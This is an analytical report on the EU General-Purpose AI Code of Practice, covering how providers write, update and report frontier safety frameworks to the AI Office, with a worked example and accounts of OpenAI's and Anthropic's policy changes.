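# The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and oversight of changes to AI companies' safety frameworks

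## The Code of Practice, who signed it and why Meta refused

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document on how developers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's binding law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 in three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. The first two concern all providers, meaning companies that develop a general-purpose model and place it on the EU market. The third concerns only the few providers with the most capable models, and covers their rules for guarding against dangerous uses and failures of those models. Until then, these companies had set such rules alone. The third chapter raises the question of whether anyone outside a company has a say when it rewrites them.

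A frontier safety framework is a document containing such rules. In it, a company names the capabilities that would worry it, such as practical help with building a biological weapon, describes how it tests for them, and commits to safeguards for models that have them. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in 2023 and an updated version in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*. Anthropic has had its Responsible Scaling Policy for about as long and had revised it several times by the summer of 2025. One revision clarified which attackers a particular security standard had to keep out. Both documents began as voluntary policies, and no regulator had to agree to a change.

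### What the AI Act requires of the largest models

The Act places its heaviest duties for model developers on those whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. Systemic risks, such as loss of human control over a model, are specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. As the European Commission explains in its questions and answers on the Code, the Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary computer calculations).

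The count of computation is broad. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) describes a developer that generates 100 synthetic training samples and keeps the best ten. If the data are not publicly accessible, the developer must count the computation used to generate all 100. A provider above the threshold may argue that its model should be exempt from the classification, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

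Article 55 gives the provider of such a model four duties. It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. And it must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack and theft. The safety framework and the procedure for changing it come from the Code; Article 55 mentions neither. The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires the provider to have a Safety and Security Framework (the Framework) and send it to the AI Office.

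Article 56 links the two texts. It tells the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice, and it requires the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, to assess whether a finished code is adequate. It also let the Commission impose common rules of its own if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, which gave the industry a reason to take part. Neither the Council's nor the Parliament's version of the Act included codes of this kind. They apparently go back to a November 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. That phrase describes the outcome fairly well, because the duties are binding and the companies had a large part in working out what they mean in practice.

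### How the Code came about and what it is worth in law

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the Commission published their first draft on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. More than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and governments made over 1,600 written submissions. The final text came more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025.

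The published chapter also has fewer commitments for models with systemic risk than the third draft, ten instead of sixteen, and it drops the key performance indicators that the second draft had attached to its commitments. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the Commission accepted in its opinion of 1 August 2025 that the Code lacks formal indicators, but found the reporting commitments adequate for the time being. It concluded that the Code "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55 (Article 53 sets out the transparency and copyright duties of all providers). The Commission records that the AI Board confirmed the Code as adequate on the same day. The Commission can reopen its assessment, and the AI Office is to review the text at least every two years.

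"Adequate" has a limited meaning here, because the Code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Commission's guidelines contrast the Code with harmonised standards, the technical norms that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply, but a signatory, meaning a provider that has signed the Code or one chapter of it, is not. The guidelines describe the Code as a temporary tool until standards exist.

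The Commission supervises signatories differently. In its guidelines, which are not binding but show how it means to enforce the Act, it says that for signatories it "will focus its enforcement activities on monitoring their adherence to the code". The AI Office then checks a company against a text the company has accepted, instead of having to work out whether some other set of measures satisfies Article 55. The Commission also speaks of "increased trust", and it may treat commitments carried out under the Code as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. During the first year, the AI Office also offered to presume good faith and help signatories that had not implemented everything at once. That year ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine began.

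According to the European Commission, a signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time, and if the text changes, signatories are invited to sign the new version. A company can therefore stop being bound by the Code's rules on Frameworks by withdrawing, but the duties in Article 55 would still apply to it.

### The signatories

On 1 August 2025 the European Commission announced the first signatories, about 26 companies including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Kroet, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*). By mid-April 2026 the list on the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had grown to 28 names. The page's 1 August 2026 version listed 21, and the same 21 were still listed on 9 September.

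Eight names disappeared from the list over those months: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta was added. The Commission gave no reason on the page. The eight may have withdrawn, or the AI Office may have concluded that some of them were ineligible. Only providers and potential future providers can sign. None of the eight is known for training large models, so their departure hardly matters for systemic risk.

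Most of the 21 signatories matter little for the Safety and Security chapter. The list does not show which companies have a model above the 10^25 threshold, but judging by the models they sell, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI clearly do, and Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI likely do. The chapter probably does not apply at present to firms such as ServiceNow, which sells business software, or Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, unless they choose to apply it to a smaller model, which the Commission allows.

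xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The European Commission states next to the list of signatories that xAI must therefore demonstrate its compliance on transparency and copyright "via alternative adequate means". The Commission accepted this arrangement although the Act had not quite foreseen it. Article 56 lets a provider of ordinary models limit itself to the Article 53 duties, but xAI took on the commitments for the most dangerous models and declined those that apply to all providers.

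That leaves perhaps seven companies whose Frameworks the chapter governs. Meta is notably absent, and no large Chinese developer appears on any of the lists, although the best models with freely downloadable weights now come from China. Releasing a model freely does not exempt it from Article 55, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to models with systemic risk.

### Meta's refusal

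Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* quotes his statement that the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He added that Meta shared some European businesses' fear that such over-reach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe".

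Kaplan did not name a chapter or measure in those remarks. His mention of frontier models may refer to the Safety and Security chapter, but it fits a general complaint about regulation just as well. His objections therefore can't be sorted by chapter, and it is a guess to say that Meta was rejecting outside oversight of safety frameworks in particular. Within two weeks, xAI had signed the safety chapter but not the other two. The Commission sets no deadline for signing, so Meta could have done the same at any time since, and it has not. This suggests, indirectly, that objections to the copyright or transparency chapters don't fully explain the refusal, though a company may have reasons for staying out of the whole scheme that have little to do with any one chapter.

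The Commission answers the charge that the Code goes beyond the Act by saying that the Code "does not impose obligations" and neither creates new ones nor extends those in the Act. That is formally right, as Meta was free to refuse to sign. But the chapter is more demanding in its detail than Article 55. It turns four short duties into ten commitments and adds a written Framework that the Act never mentions. The Code also has some influence on companies that don't sign, because the Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with it. Kaplan's complaint has some substance if it means that a voluntary text has become the standard for everyone.

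His other charge, that the Code creates legal uncertainty, looks weaker. Signatories face some uncertainty because following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance, but a company that refuses to sign faces more, because it must persuade the AI Office that its own measures, which no one has assessed in advance, are good enough.

Several companies signed despite misgivings. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company Alphabet, acknowledged that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, but remained concerned that the Act and the Code "risk slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI". His concern was similar to Kaplan's, but Google accepted all three chapters. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which suggests that it found that chapter acceptable and objected to the ones on transparency and copyright.

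Anthropic and OpenAI announced more warmly that they intended to sign, and the safety chapter resembled something both already did. Anthropic wrote that the Code's mandatory Frameworks "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy". OpenAI wrote that signing reinforced measures it had pioneered, including its Preparedness Framework, though much of its announcement was about data centres, schools and start-ups in Europe. The chapter was therefore less of a burden for these two than it would be for a company without such a policy. Meta also has a safety framework, so it could have made the same argument. Anthropic added that the best policies are flexible, and gave its repeated revisions of its own policy as an example. A company could therefore support the Code and still want to remain free to change its framework later.

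Meta was still not on the Code's list of signatories in September 2026. De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti fatti*, reported on 1 August that Meta had joined the separate code on the transparency of AI-generated content, and took this as a sign that the company had dropped its opposition in principle to European standards. That is a lot to infer, because the other code covers the marking and labelling of AI output under Article 50 of the Act, and a company can sign it without showing anyone a safety framework.

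### A provider that does not sign

A provider that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by every duty in the Act. Article 55 requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission judges whether they are adequate. In its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission expects the provider to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's measures and accounts for the differences. Under the guidelines, these reports go through the same secure filing system as the signatories' Frameworks. A provider outside the Code should also expect more requests for information and for access to its models for testing, because the AI Office will know less about how that provider works.

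The first such requests suggest that the Office means this. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office sent the letters on 24 August 2026, and by his account they show that it expects a provider to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. If Mätzler's wording reflects the Office's view, a provider that doesn't sign is still expected to do roughly what the Code asks.

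The Commission can strengthen the Code's status by approving it through an implementing act under Article 56 of the AI Act, which would give it "general validity" across the EU. The Act does not explain what that would mean for a company that never signed, but it could plausibly make the Code the only accepted route to compliance. As of September 2026, the Commission still described the Code as voluntary.

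The Commission confirmed on 30 November 2026 that Meta had informed it of the coming EU launch of its AI agent Muse, Κωστάκη (2026) reported for the Cyprus News Agency in *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but newer models do not get this extra time. If the model behind Muse crosses the threshold, Meta must notify the AI Office and show how it meets Article 55. Meta has not committed under the Code to give the Office each new version of its safety framework, so the Office would learn of a change through Meta's own compliance reports or by asking.

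## How a safety framework is written, changed and reported to the AI Office

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the rules for Frameworks in Commitment 1 of its Safety and Security chapter. The commitment's four Measures (1.1 to 1.4) cover writing a Framework, following it, updating it and notifying the AI Office. They list the subjects a Framework must address, but the company supplies nearly all of the content, including the levels of danger at which it promises to act.

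### What a Framework contains

Measure 1.1 requires the company to name and justify the trigger points at which it will run extra, lighter tests on a model. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote a template for companies called *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It proposes running these tests each time effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) doubles, after each phase of post-training, and before the model gets new tools.

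The core of the document is its risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability. The company must explain how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and outline the safeguards that each tier calls for. One of METR's sample tiers for cyber offence begins when a model can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would secure its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft by most malicious attackers. Before releasing it, the company would check the identity of customers who want its advanced cyber capabilities. METR adds that the Code prescribes none of this and that the safeguards may not be sufficient.

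For each risk with tiers, the company also estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, as long as the company gives its assumptions. Because the AI Office receives successive versions of the framework, it could use these forecasts to see whether a company moved a tier shortly before the company expected to cross it.

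The Framework must also state whether outside actors, including governments, influence a decision to proceed with a model, and by what process. According to a note in the same chairs' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), this clause "does not require input (or authorisation) from external actors", only disclosure of whether there is any. The remaining items are how the company divides responsibilities internally and how it updates the Framework.

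The law firm Paul, Weiss observed in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that the final Code had lost much of the detail on what these documents should include. It guessed that the Commission might be hoping for a consensus to emerge from the market. For example, the third draft called for an account of the safeguards "to the greatest level of detail possible", while the final version of the chapter allows a high-level description.

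### Updates, and the meaning of "confirmed"

Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to update the Framework "as appropriate" to keep it current and at least state of the art. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that describes how and why the company changed the text.

The company must also assess the Framework every 12 months, counted from the day it placed the model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined, or will materially undermine, the Framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. Examples include a change in how the company develops models that could make a risk unacceptable, a serious incident or near miss, and a safeguard that has become much less effective.

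This assessment covers adequacy and adherence. To assess adequacy, the company examines whether its processes suit the risks of its models, both now and as it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months. To assess adherence, it records each time it has not followed the Framework since the last assessment, explains why, and plans remedies where it might fail to follow it again. If the assessment shows that the Framework needs updating, the company must update it without undue delay.

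Measure 1.3 does not oblige a company to make its Framework stricter. The third draft came closer to doing so. It would have required signatories to "improve over time the effectiveness of the Framework" and take other companies' published policies into account. The chairs kept the changelog in the final text but replaced the duty to improve the Framework with a duty to keep it up to date and state of the art.

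Under Measure 1.4, a company gives the AI Office unredacted access to its Framework, and to each update, within five business days of the document being "confirmed". Samwald and colleagues define a confirmed document as one that "has received required approvals under the applicable governance procedures". These procedures are the company's own, since under Measure 1.1 the company describes in the Framework how it will determine that an update is confirmed. The AI Office has no part in them unless the company chooses to give it one, so it learns of a change after the company has decided on it. The chapter sets no waiting period, so a new version can apply as soon as it is confirmed, up to a week before the company has to give the Office access.

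The third draft defined a confirmed decision as one that had its approvals and "awaits only execution of the approved actions". The chairs apparently expected some time to pass between a decision's approval and its taking effect. But the deadline was the same five business days, and companies could act before it passed, so removing the phrase made little difference.

### Who approves and checks a change inside the company

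Since the approval is internal, it matters who gives it and who checks it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, deals with Commitment 8, under which a signatory must allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk and describe the allocation in its Framework. The chapter presumes that a company has done this properly if it follows a set arrangement:

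- Ownership of the risks lies with the executives who run research or products, because their work creates the risks.
- Support and monitoring lie with another executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- Oversight lies with a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
- Assurance lies with someone like a head of internal audit, who tells the board or that other body whether the company's processes are adequate.

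For a Framework update, this suggests that the owners propose a change, the risk officer examines it, the board committee approves it and the auditors check afterwards that everyone followed the procedure. This is an inference, because Commitment 8 covers oversight of risk management in general and does not specify who must approve a new version. A company could apparently let its chief executive confirm updates, provided the Framework describes this and a board committee oversees the whole process.

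The Commission's report concentrates on this allocation of responsibilities because "the need for clarification is greatest here". It interprets the wording in light of its context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives providers a detailed checklist. These are recommendations and do not alter the Code.

Internal audit could be a real check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), written to inform guidance on Commitment 8, describes a function with direct access to senior management and unrestricted access to internal information. Such a team could in principle examine a company more deeply and continuously than most outsiders can, but it is less useful if it answers to the executives whose work it audits. The arrangement set out in the third draft included an audit function that was organisationally independent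 of executive management and followed industry best practice, whereas the final chapter requires only that the company's internal assurance activities be "appropriate".

### A worked example

Suppose that a fictional provider notifies the Commission on Monday 3 May 2027 that its new model meets the condition for systemic risk, and launches the model on 28 June. It must confirm its Framework no later than four weeks after the notification and no later than two weeks before the launch. The first limit falls on 31 May and the second on 14 June, so the provider has until 31 May. In September it relaxes its cyber tier, which used to begin at challenges that take an expert eight hours and now begins at forty. If it uses all the time it has, and leaving public holidays aside, the dates are these:

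| Date | Event or deadline | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2027 | The provider notifies the Commission of the model | Article 52 of the AI Act |
| 31 May | Last day to confirm the Framework | Measure 1.1 |
| 7 June | Last day to give the AI Office the Framework | Measure 1.4 |
| 28 June | Launch; the Model Report is due | Measure 7.7 |
| 3 September | The provider confirms the relaxed cyber tier | Its own procedures |
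| 10 September | Last day to give the AI Office the update | Measure 1.4 |
| 28 June 2028 | The next routine Framework assessment is due | Measure 1.3 |

The Office has the first Framework three weeks before the launch, but it may not receive the relaxed tier until a week after the provider begins to apply it. The September update does not postpone the annual assessment, because the 12 months run from the launch. The update could bring an assessment forward if there are reasonable grounds to think the new tier makes the Framework inadequate, but the provider is the first to judge whether such grounds exist.

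The requirement to confirm a framework at least two weeks before a launch may not apply to later versions. Measure 1.1 refers only to "the Framework", whereas Measure 1.4 also mentions updates. Under a literal reading, the provider could confirm the relaxed tier on Friday 25 June, launch on Monday and send the AI Office the new text on 2 July. The recitals call for an interpretation that serves the chapter's purpose, so the AI Office could argue that such a last-minute change defeats the two-week rule.

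### What limits a weakening

The provider cannot simply delete its cyber tier, because cyber offence is one of four risks for which every signatory needs measurable tiers. The other three are loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For each of the four, the Framework must contain at least one tier that the model has not reached.

The provider can change the threshold, but Measure 4.1 then requires it to justify the new one by showing how its use of the tiers ensures that both the cyber risk and the model's overall risk are acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests understated what the model can do, the model improves later or users get around the safeguards.

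Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with the development, sale or use of a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, and must also add safeguards and assess the risks again. The rule is firm, but the company uses its own criteria to decide whether the risks are acceptable. If the model in the example can solve challenges that take an expert fifteen hours, it is above the cyber tier in August, and the provider needs the stricter safeguards to call the risk acceptable. In September the same model is below the tier and may pass without them.

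Measure 4.2 therefore holds a company to the Framework it has at the time. Any dispute about a weakened Framework has to focus on the justification for the new tier. A poor justification would breach Measure 4.1, and Article 55 of the Act would require the company to mitigate the risk regardless of its Framework.

Earlier drafts set stricter requirements for the tiers. The second draft required them to follow a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The chairs dropped this because it contradicted the companies' freedom to define tiers in different ways. The third draft still required at least one tier at which the company regarded the risk as unacceptable, particularly without safeguards, whereas the final chapter requires only a tier that the model has not reached. The third draft also tied the criteria to best practices endorsed by recognised international bodies, or to AI Office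 guidance where available.

### Whether the standard itself could fall

The other limit is that a Framework must be at least state of the art. Samwald and colleagues define best practice as what is "accepted amongst providers" of models with systemic risk as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks at a given time. They define the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". METR concludes that companies must exceed best practice.

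The standard for best practice could fall if all the providers, of which there are few, weakened their Frameworks together. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs wrote that they had drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these obligations. The definition protects against this decline to some extent because it depends on what providers accept as best, and a company that drops an expensive test may still think it the best one available. But if several companies argue in public that the test was never very informative, what they accept as best will have changed too.

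The state of the art is harder to lower, since the companies do not control all of the research. If a university or a government institute has shown that one test finds dangerous capabilities that others miss, that finding still holds after every company has stopped using the test. Outside research therefore helps protect standards for methods, such as ways of testing a model or securing its weights, but it does much less for thresholds. Whether a cyber tier should begin at eight hours or forty is partly a judgement about how much risk the public should bear, and research alone can't settle that. The AI Office could cite a company that kept the stricter tier as evidence of where the forefront of governance lies. If all the companies loosened their tiers at once, the Office would lose that comparison, though it could still point to the older versions of their frameworks in its files.

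A company can also present a relaxation of its framework as progress. Under one of the recitals, more efficient alternatives count as advancing the state of the art if they produce equal or better safety. The company has to demonstrate that safety is at least equal, which should be possible for a more efficient test but is much harder for a higher threshold.

The third draft let the AI Office confirm in guidance what counted as state of the art and list evaluation methods that did not. The final definition of "state of the art" leaves this out, although another recital still has signatories interpret the chapter in accordance with the Office's guidance. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that the Office is enforcing against "definitions it has little power over". She is largely right about the chapter's wording.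 She also writes that nothing compels providers to disclose choices, such as when to stop testing, as decisions. That goes too far for signatories, because Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of key risk management decisions and show these to the Office on request.

### What else the AI Office and the public receive

The Framework assessment would help the Office judge a relaxed tier, because it records whether the company's rules are adequate and where the company has broken them. No clause requires the company to send the assessment to the Office, but it very likely falls under Measure 10.1, which would let the Office obtain it on request. The third draft would have required the company to send an unredacted adequacy assessment to the Office within five business days of its confirmation, and to the board or another independent body within five business days of its completion.

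Providers had complained about the paperwork, and the chairs wanted to streamline it, so in the third draft they moved the review of past adherence into the updates of Model Reports, which go to the Office automatically. In the final text they moved it back into the Framework assessment, so the Office now has to request a company's record of its own breaches.

The Office receives the Model Report without having to ask for it. Under Commitment 7, the company must deliver it by the time the model launches, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. The company must explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it decided to proceed. It must also include the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and describe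 its safeguards and their limitations. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late (19 July in the example), but it must send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding. For its most capable models, the company must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless, for example, the model has not changed.

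Model Reports show what a tier means in practice. The Office learns from the September update that the threshold has moved from eight hours to forty, and from the June report that the model on sale is at fifteen. If the company then drops the identity checks, it probably has to revise the report, since its case for the model's safety rested partly on them. A company that deliberately changes a model on the market must finish the new risk assessment and the revised report before the change goes live. Changes to the Framework don't have to follow this order. The company may still send the Office the revised report up to five business days after confirming it.

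Comparing companies is harder. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats when they evaluate biological risk. They also have considerable discretion over what they tell the AI Office. This makes it hard to establish what best practice is, and so to show that a company has fallen below it.

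The public receives much less than the AI Office. Measure 10.2 requires a company to publish summaries of its Framework, its Model Reports and their updates, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The company may leave out whatever would undermine its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The measure sets no deadline for publication. A company need not publish a Framework summary if each of its models is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model that meets the chapter's conditions.

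In the second draft, companies had to publish both documents, with redactions. The chairs made publication conditional in the third draft, to align it better with the Act, and reduced the published Framework to a summary in the final text. An outsider might therefore learn about the forty-hour tier months after the provider adopted it, or never. Measure 10.2 also does not clearly entitle anyone outside the AI Office to see the changelog that explains it.

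## What companies have done with their safety policies under the Code

OpenAI and Anthropic now each keep two safety documents, one written to meet legal requirements and one voluntary policy that predates the Code. The Code's rules on updates apply only to the Framework that a company files with the AI Office, so their effect depends on which promises the company puts in it. The filings are confidential, so outsiders have to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

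### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, almost ten months after the Commission named the company among the Code's first signatories. The document is the safety framework that OpenAI must publish under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026. It is also the public summary of the unpublished Framework that OpenAI has under the Code. The older Preparedness Framework remains in effect. OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach and said that the new document applies relevant parts of it to specific regulatory obligations.

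OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet "baseline legal requirements". The framework covers the company's released models, and covers unreleased models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can go further than the law and doesn't depend on any legal threshold for training computation.

The governance framework sets out three tiers for each of three risk areas: cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A model in the second biological and chemical tier can give novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 could. A model in the third tier can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole production cycle without human intervention. OpenAI also decides in advance which test results indicate that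 a model may have reached a tier, but the public document describes the tiers only in words and does not give those results. If OpenAI raised one of these thresholds, as the fictional provider in the previous section did when it moved from eight hours to forty, the wording of the published tier could stay the same.

OpenAI has published no tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before release. It also describes its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks, so either the unpublished Framework contains more on manipulation or OpenAI has a gap to explain to the AI Office. Even so, the Code seems to have widened the range of risks OpenAI covers.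 *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework had stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. A year later, OpenAI covered manipulation again, but in a document separate from the voluntary Preparedness Framework.

Section 7 of the governance framework covers changes. The Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises on safety decisions), several named officers or the executive leadership may propose an update, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents material updates "for oversight" to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that is legally the provider in the EU. OpenAI also publishes a changelog with its reasons within 30 days.

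The section's heading mentions an "approval process", but the text does not state who approves an update or mention any approver outside the company. This matters because the Code's five-day deadline for notifying the AI Office runs from approval. The unpublished Framework should specify who approves updates. The public cannot check how much influence the directors of an Irish subsidiary have over decisions made by the parent company's researchers. The 30-day promise goes further than the Code, which sets no deadline for publication. It matches California's law, which requires large developers to publish material changes to their frameworks, with a justification, within 30 days.

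OpenAI assesses its safety framework at least every 12 months. It measures this period from the dates the California law and the Code took effect, whereas under the Code the period starts when a model is placed on the market. OpenAI promises that if an assessment finds it has not followed the Code's requirements, it will produce a remediation plan and, where appropriate, update the framework.

### The Preparedness Framework in practice

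OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework had a more visible effect in 2026 than its public governance framework. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The public governance framework has no equivalent rule for a model still in development and states only that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

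Eleven days later, after a security incident involving another of its models, OpenAI concluded that the policy was no longer enough. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and new monitoring that inspects a model's internal activity at every token, with an alert due within 30 minutes. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the overhead at about a fifth of computing capacity. OpenAI gave a narrower estimate of roughly 20% of the inference computation being monitored. It added that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring these safeguards together. Until it does, some of its strictest current rules are in a blog post, which it can revise without following the procedure in either framework. The AI Office might still see them in a Model Report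 if OpenAI relies on the monitoring to argue that a model is safe.

On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with no human directing the individual steps. This is very close to the third and highest cyber tier in the governance framework. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so if Astra is in the third tier, OpenAI needs to add a fourth before it can place the model on the EU market in line with the Code. OpenAI should also send that update to the AI Office with a changelog.

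Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. The governance framework has no such clause. A signatory to the Code has to show that its own model's risks are acceptable, and a competitor's lower standards would not obviously help it do so.

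### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect. The framework covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control. It also sets out tiers for evaluating models. Anthropic wrote that it would use the framework to comply with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

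The EU's requirements are probably among the others, since Anthropic had signed the Code by then, but the announcement did not mention the Code. The announced list of risks also leaves out harmful manipulation, so the California document as described would not satisfy the Code. Anthropic may have filed an extended version or a separate Framework. The introduction to version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy fits either possibility because it leaves legal requirements that go beyond the policy to "separate documents". It is not public which of these the AI Office holds.

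### Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Up to version 2.2, Anthropic's policy contained a promise that did not depend on what its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

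Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, withdrew that promise in its general form. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following [the recommendations] unilaterally". Its reason is a collective action problem: if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

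For new biological weapons, Anthropic's own plans differ widely from what its policy recommends for the industry. Once a model could significantly help expert teams create weapons far worse than past pandemics, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more uses. These include classifiers that block dangerous answers and controls on who may bypass them. Anthropic recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get around the safeguards or steal the model. That would probably require security at about Level 4 on a scale from the think tank RAND, a level meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers.

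Anthropic's new policy still contains some firm commitments. If the company has clear evidence that it is well ahead of all competitors with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The policy also adds duties that the old one lacked, including a published Risk Report every three to six months and, in some cases, outside review of that report.

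Anthropic then revised the policy four times in less than five months, reaching version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. The Responsible Scaling Policy is not the Framework, so these revisions would have triggered the Code's update rules only where Anthropic made the same change to the Framework it had filed. The table sorts the main changes by whether a Framework must cover their subject. This sorting is an inference from the Code's wording, because neither Anthropic nor the AI Office has published one.

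| Version (2026) | Change | Would it belong in a Framework? |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February | New safeguards for each capability threshold | Yes, if the Framework relied on the old ones |
| 3.0, 24 February | Industry recommendations and a roadmap of non-binding goals | No |
| 3.1, 2 April | Clearer definition of automated AI research | Yes, if its loss-of-control tiers use the definition |
| 3.2, 29 April | More power over outside reviews for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company | Perhaps, as part of the allocation of responsibilities |
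| 3.3, 26 May | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Yes, if its tiers use the threshold |
| 3.4, 8 July | Narrower threshold for automated AI research | Yes, if its tiers use the threshold |
| 3.4, 8 July | Full Risk Reports for at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Probably not |

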